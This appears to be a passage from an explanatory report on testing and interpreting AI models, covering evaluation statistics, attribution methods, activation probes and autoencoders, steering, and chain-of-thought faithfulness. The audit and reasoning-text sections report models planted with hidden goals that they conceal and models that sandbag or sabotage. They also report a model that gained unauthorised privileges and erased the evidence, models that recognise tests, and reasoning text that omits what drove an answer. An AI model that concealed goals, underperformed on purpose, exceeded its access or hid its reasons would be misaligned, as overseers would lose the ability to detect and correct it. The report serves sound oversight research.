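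Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail because they lack the ability, since nearly every model got at least one answer right in nearly every family. That is a weak test, because one success in 16 tries across four questions is enough to pass. The middle columns suggest otherwise for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which gets 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right every time. Nearly all its errors come from about 2% of the questions, which it almost always gets wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is inconsistent, with a gap of 31 points between the same two measures. Asking several times and taking the most common answer can correct occasional slips, but not an error that the model makes every time.

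A language model that classified the wrong answers attributed 73% of them to visual perception, and a second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and miscounting objects. More reasoning helped much less with these errors than with others. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 55% to 97.5% on families of mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

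These results show that people are poor judges of what a model will find hard. Among the wider set of questions that people attempted, they did best on the visual ones and worst on mathematics and rule-following, the reverse of the models' order. An employee who double-checks the assistant's arithmetic but trusts its reading of a scanned chart may be checking the wrong thing. The results do not show that models are less reliable than people. A single person got 91% of the initial questions in the final set right, which is below the best models' accuracy, and nobody tested people on 16 tries.

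Such failures are also difficult to turn into a usable statement of a limitation. When one of the 12 best models failed somewhere in a family, it usually got the other three questions right every time, so "cannot count objects in pictures" would be too broad. Different models tended to fail on the same question, which suggests that the failures were not random. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, but their failures do not explain what makes it hard.

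Some limitations are easy to see. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting tangled loops or connected regions. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems (11%), and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Three people averaged 96%. No model solved any of the five tangled-loop problems, so a designer could have warned users not to rely on those versions for that task.

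### What the number of tests can establish

Small error rates add up when a task has several steps. Suppose the bank's assistant has to read five documents for each application and reads each one correctly with a probability of 0.97. If the errors are independent, the chance that it reads all five correctly is

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

so about one application in seven will contain a mistake.

Errors are often not independent. In Kelly and colleagues' results, the five best models averaged about 97% on single tries. If their errors had been independent, they would have got all 16 answers in a family right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶), but they did so 86% of the time because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. The bank's assistant might likewise misread nearly every handwritten form and no typed ones. In that case, 86% would be too low for most applicants and far too high for those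 who fill in their forms by hand.

A test with no failures at all also leaves room for a fair number of them. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, one sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*. For 300 tests:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

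A system that fails once in 100 uses would still pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, when no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of tests. At 10,000 uses a day, a failure rate of 1% means 100 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but 300 tests cannot establish that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the bank would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

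Even then, the limit holds only if the test cases are a random sample of real use, which a set of only salaried applicants would not be. The bank could search deliberately for unusual cases, much as Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already answered wrongly. Such a search finds limitations faster than random sampling does, but it does not show how often they will matter. Kelly and colleagues caution that their questions are not a uniform sample of everyday ones, so a model that misses 3% of them will probably do better in ordinary use. The bank would therefore need a targeted search to learn which applicants the model handles badly, and a random sample of its applications to learn how common those applicants are. If the search finds none, the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

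### Forecasting abilities before testing

Developers can test a finished model only after they have paid to train it, so they would like to know beforehand what it will be able to do. They can predict some things well. The most predictable is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls steadily as models grow and train on more data.

Designers can also forecast the rest of a training run from its early part, at least when the curves are smooth. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and had language models and statistical methods predict the rest of each run from its first 20%. On loss curves, the best language model's error was 66% lower than that of assuming the last observed value would not change, and the best purely statistical method's error was 62% lower. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement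 learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs, the reductions were 43% and 13%. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

Designers cannot tell from a loss curve whether a model will be able to read a contract. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the set-up could alter the pattern. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, although the groups used several of the same training datasets.

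More recent work is somewhat more encouraging. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) still describes the record as mixed, but cites a finding that loss corresponds to ability as long as the training data stay the same. That finding is more useful to a developer who is only making a model larger than to one who is also changing the data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces loss with other early measures, which predicted accuracy on tasks across an 18-fold increase in computation with about half the error of existing methods. Language models can also estimate benchmark scores from a description of the test. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that these estimates were useful for judging which benchmarks would be harder, but that exact scores remained difficult to predict.

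Sudden jumps in ability are the hardest to foresee, though some have warning signs. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined copies of small language models saved at different stages of training. The models abruptly learned to continue a repeated random sequence by copying it. One stage earlier, an internal component that the skill depends on was already about ten times as active as at the start. The researchers knew which component to watch because others had worked out how this simple skill operates. Nobody has identified the components that an ability such as planning a cyberattack depends on.

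People also forecast the progress of the field as a whole. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the predictions of 421 people, most of whom said they had some experience in AI, with the best results at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
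| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 55% (72% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The scores in brackets include o3, an OpenAI model whose results came out around the time of the survey. The forecasts were close on research tasks and mathematics, too high on software faults, and 20 points too low on cybersecurity. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. This miss alone proves little, since events with a 30% chance happen often, but the respondents' reasons are more informative. According to Epoch AI, they did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

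Over a longer period, forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen. The leaders' accuracy may come partly from seeing models before release, in which case their forecasts depend partly on the results of the tests they were supposed to predict.

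## How designers trace what produced a decision

Tests show which cases a model gets wrong, but not why. If the bank's engineers find that the loan model refuses applicants with seasonal incomes, they need to know what led to the refusals before they can fix the model. A model that scores each case from a short list of features is fairly easy to study through its inputs and outputs. With language models, researchers also examine the activations, and the results are less certain.

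### Models that score listed features

The standard way to divide a score among features is Shapley attribution. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features, and the winnings are the model's output. The method gives the model one feature at a time, notes how much each one changes the output on arrival, and averages this over every possible order. The share of feature *i* is

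φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where *n* is the number of features and *v*(S) is the output when the model has only the features in the set S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

Suppose a model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay. Its output is 0.2 with neither income nor credit history, 0.5 with income only, 0.4 with history only and 0.9 with both. Income adds 0.3 if it comes first (0.5 − 0.2) and 0.5 if it comes second (0.9 − 0.4), so its share, the average of the two, is 0.4. History adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its share is 0.3. The shares add up to 0.7, the difference between the output with both features and the output with neither.

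Income adds 0.3 on its own, and history adds 0.2. Another 0.2 arises only when the model has both, and the method splits it equally, so income's share is 0.4 and history's is 0.3. Someone who sees only those shares cannot tell that the features interact.

The shares also depend on how the engineer represents "without income". Most models cannot run with a blank, so the engineer has to fill in something, such as the average income or the incomes of randomly chosen customers. Random values can produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Twenty features have more than a million possible subsets, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them.

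Even an exact measure of each input's share in a decision describes only the model. A large share for income in a loan decision does not show that a pay rise would make the applicant more likely to repay. And if the model infers birthplace from the home address, the influence of birthplace is counted as part of the address's share.

A counterfactual explanation helps an applicant by describing a change that would have reversed the decision, for example "We would have approved the loan if your income had been €3,000 higher." Software searches for the smallest change to the application that would lead the model to approve it, using a rule for comparing the size of different changes. Anyone who can query the model can check the result by submitting the altered application.

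A refused loan application may have dozens of counterfactual explanations, each describing a change that would have led to approval, and the bank chooses which to report. It could mention income and leave out the postcode. The software may also suggest impossible changes, such as being ten years younger, unless the engineers rule them out. Each explanation holds only if everything else stays the same. An applicant who changes jobs to earn an extra €3,000 will have spent less time in their current job, and the model may refuse them again for that reason.

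Designers can also misread these tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools, including SHAP, a popular program for Shapley attribution, and surveyed another 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. An engineer who sees a large share of a score attributed to income should therefore change the income on some real applications and check whether the score moves as expected.

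### Reading a language model's activations

A language model's input may be thousands of tokens long, and its output may depend on information that no single word expresses, such as an estimate of the user's native language. Researchers look for such information in the model's activations.

A probe is a small classifier that scores a model's activations for one concept. To build one for insecure code, researchers record the model's activations on examples of secure and insecure code, then fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* expects probes to be useful for monitoring because activations correspond to the model's own reasoning and the model cannot easily control them. It also warns that a probe may fail on data unlike its training examples. If researchers have no real examples of a dangerous output, they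 must train the probe on artificial ones, and it may not recognise real cases.

A probe can find only a concept that someone thought to label. A high score also does not show that the model used the concept. A probe might read an applicant's birthplace from the activations of the bank's assistant even if birthplace had no effect on the decision.

Sparse dictionaries avoid the need to choose concepts beforehand. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild each activation vector *h* from a few entries in a large dictionary:

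h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + residue

Each *d* is a direction in activation space, called a feature, and each *a* is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any given input. A person or a language model labels each feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a label that works well on one set of texts may fail on another. The residue has no label, and a concept that was rare in the dictionary's training texts may have no feature.

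In 2026 researchers at Anthropic replaced the dictionary with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They scored the result by the fraction of variance explained, where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation and *h̄* the average one:

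FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The descriptions scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is the score for always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction, so they lost between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation. A high score does not mean a description is true, because the score measures only how closely the reconstructed vector matches the original. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They can check claims about the text by reading it, but this does not work for claims about the model's reasoning.

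The method also takes a lot of computation. It generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so a full reading of a 10,000-token conversation would take millions of tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions by having another model reward true ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that some scores on audit tasks fell late in training while reconstruction kept improving, perhaps because the information that helps rebuild an activation is not always what an auditor needs.

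### Testing whether a feature has an effect

Researchers test whether a pattern in a model's activations affects the output by changing that pattern. In steering, they add a vector to the activations while the model runs and compare the output with what the model produces without it. The vector is often the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one containing an honest reply and one containing a dishonest reply.

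Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyme about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model normally ended the next line with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

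Another of their experiments rules out the possibility that this worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector, although the edit named no number.

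Steering can also produce the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) steered models towards honesty to make them disclose hidden tendencies, but the models often reported faults they did not have.

An attribution graph is a diagram that traces how a model got from a prompt to a single output. Researchers start with the prompt, the output and the dictionary features that were active. They then use gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would alter another, to estimate how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

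Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew such a graph after Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a calculation tool's result. The correct answer to the user's problem was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", which was active while the model read the question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. The model had apparently worked out the answer before it called the tool.

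An attribution graph has the same gaps and doubtful labels as the dictionary of features it is built from. Its arrows are estimates, which researchers need to confirm by changing the features. Each graph also covers only one output, so this one does not show how often the model would overrule a tool, or whether it would do so when the tool was right.

### What the methods have found in recent models

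In the clearest success, researchers traced a fault to its source in the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it. In one conversation, the user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They suspected faulty training examples and found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

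Other findings are harder to confirm. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions contained signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a test of destructive coding, the figure was 16%, although the model never mentioned a test. The researchers counted a conversation if any of 50 sampled tokens showed such signs, so the percentages allow comparisons between tests but do not measure how strongly the model suspected one. On a blackmail test, the descriptions showed fewer signs than the model's own text. As a check, the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, and the signs became rarer or stayed the same in all of them.

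Bazzani and Mossing cite two findings from Anthropic's pre-release audits. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain unauthorised privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence, and the descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, descriptions referred to a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. *Would this change your answer?* points out that Anthropic's system cards mostly hedge such findings because there is no known truth to check them against.

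### Blind audits of planted tendencies

Researchers test the methods by training a known tendency into a model and asking others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented research papers claiming that reward models, the programs that score outputs during training, have dozens of odd preferences, such as chocolate in every recipe. They also trained it to satisfy these preferences and conceal the reason. Four teams then tried to find the hidden goal.

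Later exercises varied the task. In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same puzzle to AI agents, as it describes in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners looked for models that deliberately underperform, in an exercise that Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own procedure on models that sabotaged its work and made no effort to hide it. The results vary widely:

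| Exercise | Auditors | Target | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 4 human teams | 1 model with a hidden goal | Sparse dictionaries, training data and conversation; one team had no access to the model's internals or training data | 3 of 4 teams found the goal |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | AI agents | Same puzzle | Sparse dictionaries, search of training data | 13% of single agents succeeded; 42% when many pooled their findings |
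| Taylor and colleagues | 1 human team | 5 models, 2 of them underperforming | Prompts and probes, then further training | 1 of 5 models classified correctly, then 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 1 person with an AI agent | 5 models, 3 of them saboteurs | About 2,100 test conversations | 5 of 5 correct |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agents, 16 runs per model and tool | 56 models with 14 tendencies | Conversation alone or with one of 12 added tools | 35.5% with conversation alone, 58.0% with the best tool |
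| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | AI agents | A model with the same kind of hidden goal as in Marks's study | Descriptions of activations, no training data | 12–15%, against under 3% without the descriptions |

Taylor's team did worse than chance at identifying the underperforming models. In the first phase, it missed one of the two and wrongly flagged the three others. The opposing team had taught some models harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, and these triggered the probes. Training each model on a single correct answer was the most effective method. It restored both underperforming models to full performance but also improved some of the others, so it was better for removing underperformance than for detecting it.

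In Treutlein's exercise, the human auditor was essential. The AI agent's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its test conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence was lost when the agent summarised thousands of conversations. The auditor found it by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behaviour.

In Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison, the best tools used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, and did not look inside the target. Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but reduced it by three to four points on the groups most strongly trained against confession. Steering towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%, because the agents pursued false confessions.

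These rates don't count false alarms, since an agent could make ten guesses and succeed if any was right. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports how an AI auditor judged an ordinary Llama model with nothing planted in it. The auditor correctly concluded that there was no hidden quirk only 8% of the time when the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, and about half of the time with two other prompts. It often reported a vague goal such as maximising user engagement.

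Planted tendencies may not be a fair test of the tools. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train small models to show harmless tendencies, such as a preference for Italian food. Models within each group showed the tendency about equally often, but the training method greatly affected how easily four tools could detect it. Detection was often hardest when the researchers had mixed the relevant examples into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise. Success on models given a narrow extra stage of training may therefore overstate what the tools can do.

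Other models may show their tendencies too weakly for an auditor to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 models from AuditBench. A model passed if it showed its tendency in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so finding nothing in one of the other six may not mean the auditor's tool is flawed.

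### The dispute over sparse dictionaries

Sparse dictionaries were the most prominent interpretability method when Google DeepMind's team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* in 2025. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data, simple probes on the raw activations did better than probes on dictionary features, and the team made research on sparse dictionaries a lower priority. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists this work alongside the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which argues for judging methods by their progress on concrete tasks instead of aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks.

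Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). They accept that a probe may be better when researchers have labelled examples of the concept they are looking for, but argue that a sparse autoencoder can reveal concepts nobody thought to label, which a probe cannot do.

One of Sheshadri and colleagues' cases supports this reply. A model was sceptical of AI regulation only when users discussed specific laws. Agents found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse dictionary, whose features pointed them towards AI policy. However, they succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools, and dictionaries helped little overall across the models. For a model that cheated on programming problems, the dictionary produced features about test formats, but the agents failed to work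 out what those features meant.

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit, a dictionary trained on general text produced a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model. Earlier agents had succeeded with dictionaries trained on the same data as the target model, which included the invented papers. A dictionary trained on the target's own data may mainly be a way of searching that data, and is less useful to an auditor who does not know which data caused a fault. Szablewski and colleagues left dictionaries out of their main results because they got so little valid signal from them.

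The evidence so far favours Google DeepMind's position on detecting known concepts. Dictionaries can help discover new concepts, but newer tools have usually done better in direct comparisons. The best-established remaining use of dictionaries is in attribution graphs, such as the one used to confirm why Claude had ignored the calculation tool.

### Explaining one output and understanding the whole model

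Researchers can sometimes explain a single output of a language model without looking inside the model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the applicant's missing €3,000. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2.

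The researchers used thousands of such experiments to test tools that read activations. Claude Opus 4.8 saw a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and had to predict whether the change would alter the behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it also had a sparse dictionary, written descriptions of the activations, or a model that answers questions about activations. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the change altered the behaviour.

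This need not conflict with the successes in blind audits, because the tasks differ. A planted tendency often appears in the activations as a concept that is out of place in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary error is usually something in the prompt, so an investigator learns little from finding it in the activations. The researchers did not allow steering, because it comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to foresee. Their result therefore does not count against methods that change activations.

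Understanding the whole model would mean knowing how it behaves under all conditions, including those nobody has tried. An attribution graph covers only one output, and an audit covers only the tendencies its auditors find. A clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden tendencies. On the hardest group of models in AuditBench, agents found the planted tendency in 22% of runs on average. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 50% chance that its assistant has a hidden tendency, and an equally effective audit finds nothing. Even if such audits never raised false alarms, the chance would fall only to 44% (0.39/0.89).

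## What reasoning text and action records show

An engineer who wants to know why the bank's assistant refused a particular applicant can start with the reasoning text it wrote before answering, rather than with its activations. The text takes a few minutes to read, is mostly in ordinary words, and concerns this one decision, which makes it the most readable trace the model leaves. But the assistant may have written a sensible case for refusal and still have refused for some other reason.

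### How a model comes to write reasoning text

A language model produces one token at a time, normally with a fixed number of processing steps for each. Some problems need more steps than that. Because the text written so far is part of the input for the next token, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. For example, to work out a seasonal worker's yearly income from six invoices, it can write a running total after each invoice and compare the last total with the bank's minimum.

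At first, people got reasoning text by asking for it in the prompt. Developers now also train models to produce it through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write the kind of text that led to high scores. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, the company's models learn through this training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

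The score usually depends on the final answer, so it does not directly reward reasoning text for being clear or true. Davies and Bearman (2026) warn in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that if training penalises certain content in that text, a model may learn to leave the content out while behaving as before. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on GPT-6 Astra.

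### Readability and faithfulness

Suppose the assistant writes "inc seas, ann ok, hist thin → R" and refuses the loan. This may be an accurate record of its steps, but it is unreadable to the applicant and perhaps to the clerk. Now suppose the assistant writes three clear paragraphs about a short credit history, although it would have approved the same application from a different postcode. Anyone can follow that text, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the postcode, which decided the case.

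Readability is the easier of the two to measure. Davies and Bearman recommend a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model gives the ratings after researchers have calibrated it against human ratings. The ratings do not measure whether the reasoning is correct or faithful. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues also measure coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output (*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2025). Coverage helps a person check an answer, but it does not establish faithfulness, because a complete argument for refusing a loan may not be the one that led to the refusal.

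Researchers cannot directly compare a model's reasoning text with its computation, so they test faithfulness indirectly. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. To detect this, researchers change something in the prompt that affects the answer and check whether the text mentions it. The model may also need to write at some length in order to compute, even though the words do not describe the computation. To test for this, researchers cut the text short or insert mistakes and check whether the answer changes. They can also paraphrase the text. If performance drops, the exact wording carried information that an ordinary reader would miss. Davies and Bearman conclude that no single test is enough and that developers should report a set of them.

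Even good evidence that reasoning text is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's computation, would not show that a reader can use the text to catch errors. A program that reads the text may also catch a model's errors when nobody has verified that the text is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) makes both points.

### The planted-hint test

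Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied this test to 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
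4. A judge, usually another language model, decides in each of these cases whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple proportion:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose text acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

If a hint changes 100 answers and the text acknowledges it in 70 of them, the rate is 70%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Young, they attributed answers to authority figures, or arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the positions of the right answers formed a pattern. Models followed these cues without mentioning them. In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Reasoning texts that left out such a hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

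The rates in Young's study are higher. Five kinds of written hint changed 10,276 answers, about a third of those given with those hints, and the reasoning text acknowledged the hint for 69.7% of the changed answers. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

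The rate also depended on the type of hint and the method used to judge the text. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched for phrases such as "professor believes", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining texts to a panel of three AI judges.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
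|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row has the widest gap. The models apparently mentioned the professor almost every time, but in nearly half the cases they wrote as if the professor's opinion had not settled the matter. Whether that counts as faithful depends on what the reader needs. The mention would help an engineer looking for possible influences, but an applicant contesting a decision would be misled about its basis.

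A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge were used. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed. Chance also affects the rate, because a model whose answer varies at random will sometimes give the hinted answer, and the test then counts its text as unfaithful for omitting a hint that had no effect.

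People who see only the answer are also less likely to learn of the hint's influence than people who read the reasoning. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. If the bank's assistant behaved like this, the engineers could find an influence in its reasoning that its letter to the applicant never mentioned.

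### Results for a newer model

If a test includes only cases where a planted change affected the answer, a judge that always answers "affected" gets a perfect score. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, presents a set of tests developed at OpenAI that corrects for this. In some of them, a second model reads the prompt and the reasoning text and judges whether a planted change affected the answer. Its score is the share of affected cases it identifies correctly multiplied by the share of unaffected cases it identifies correctly. A judge that gets 80% of the first and 90% of the second scores 0.72, while one that always answers "affected" scores 1 × 0 = 0.

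OpenAI used these tests to compare GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At most lengths of reasoning text, someone reading only that text could tell less about what Astra had done than about what Sol had done. This was mainly because Astra writes less, and sometimes writes nothing before it acts or answers. When both models wrote at length, most of the difference disappeared.

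It remained in a test on health questions in which the planted change was a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning text gave what looked like an independent justification. Yet Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. A patient reading the answer may therefore learn of an influence that an engineer reading the reasoning would miss. The open-weight models showed the opposite pattern.

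According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's recent system cards consistently report some unfaithful reasoning, but less in the company's more powerful models. Results vary among developers, but they use different tests, so the results cannot establish which company's models are more faithful.

### Training a model to write text that others can check

Since ordinary training does not reward readability, researchers have tried adding a reward for it. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a prover-verifier game on school mathematics problems. The prover, a strong model, writes solutions, and the verifier, a much smaller model, estimates how likely each one is to be correct.

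The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then use the known right answers to retrain the verifier on both kinds of solution, and repeat the game. The sneaky solutions train the verifier not to accept anything that merely looks good, so the helpful prover must write solutions that even a weak reader can tell apart from convincing wrong ones.

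Over successive rounds of training, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only the small model had checked solutions during training. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, but people found its solutions easier to check. The game also requires problems with known answers, which a bank has for arithmetic but not for most judgements about people.

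The game rewards solutions for being correct and convincing, whether or not they describe how the model found the answer. That matters to an applicant asking why the bank refused them, though it need not matter to someone checking a calculation. Other methods aim for faithfulness. Young describes one in which the model translates a question into a computer program, which then produces the answer, so the written steps are certain to be the ones that led to it. The bank could use this method to apply its income rules, but not to judge whether an employer's letter looks genuine, because nobody can write that judgement as a short program.

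### How training has changed reasoning text

Some evidence suggests that rewarding only correct answers makes reasoning text less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that training for brevity does not necessarily reduce faithfulness, which it measured with the same kind of prediction test as Mayne and colleagues.

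The reasoning text of some leading models has become harder to read. Davies and Bearman cite work in which such models departed from standard English and used words in ways that people find unnatural. In an incident report, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside its agents' original reasoning text.

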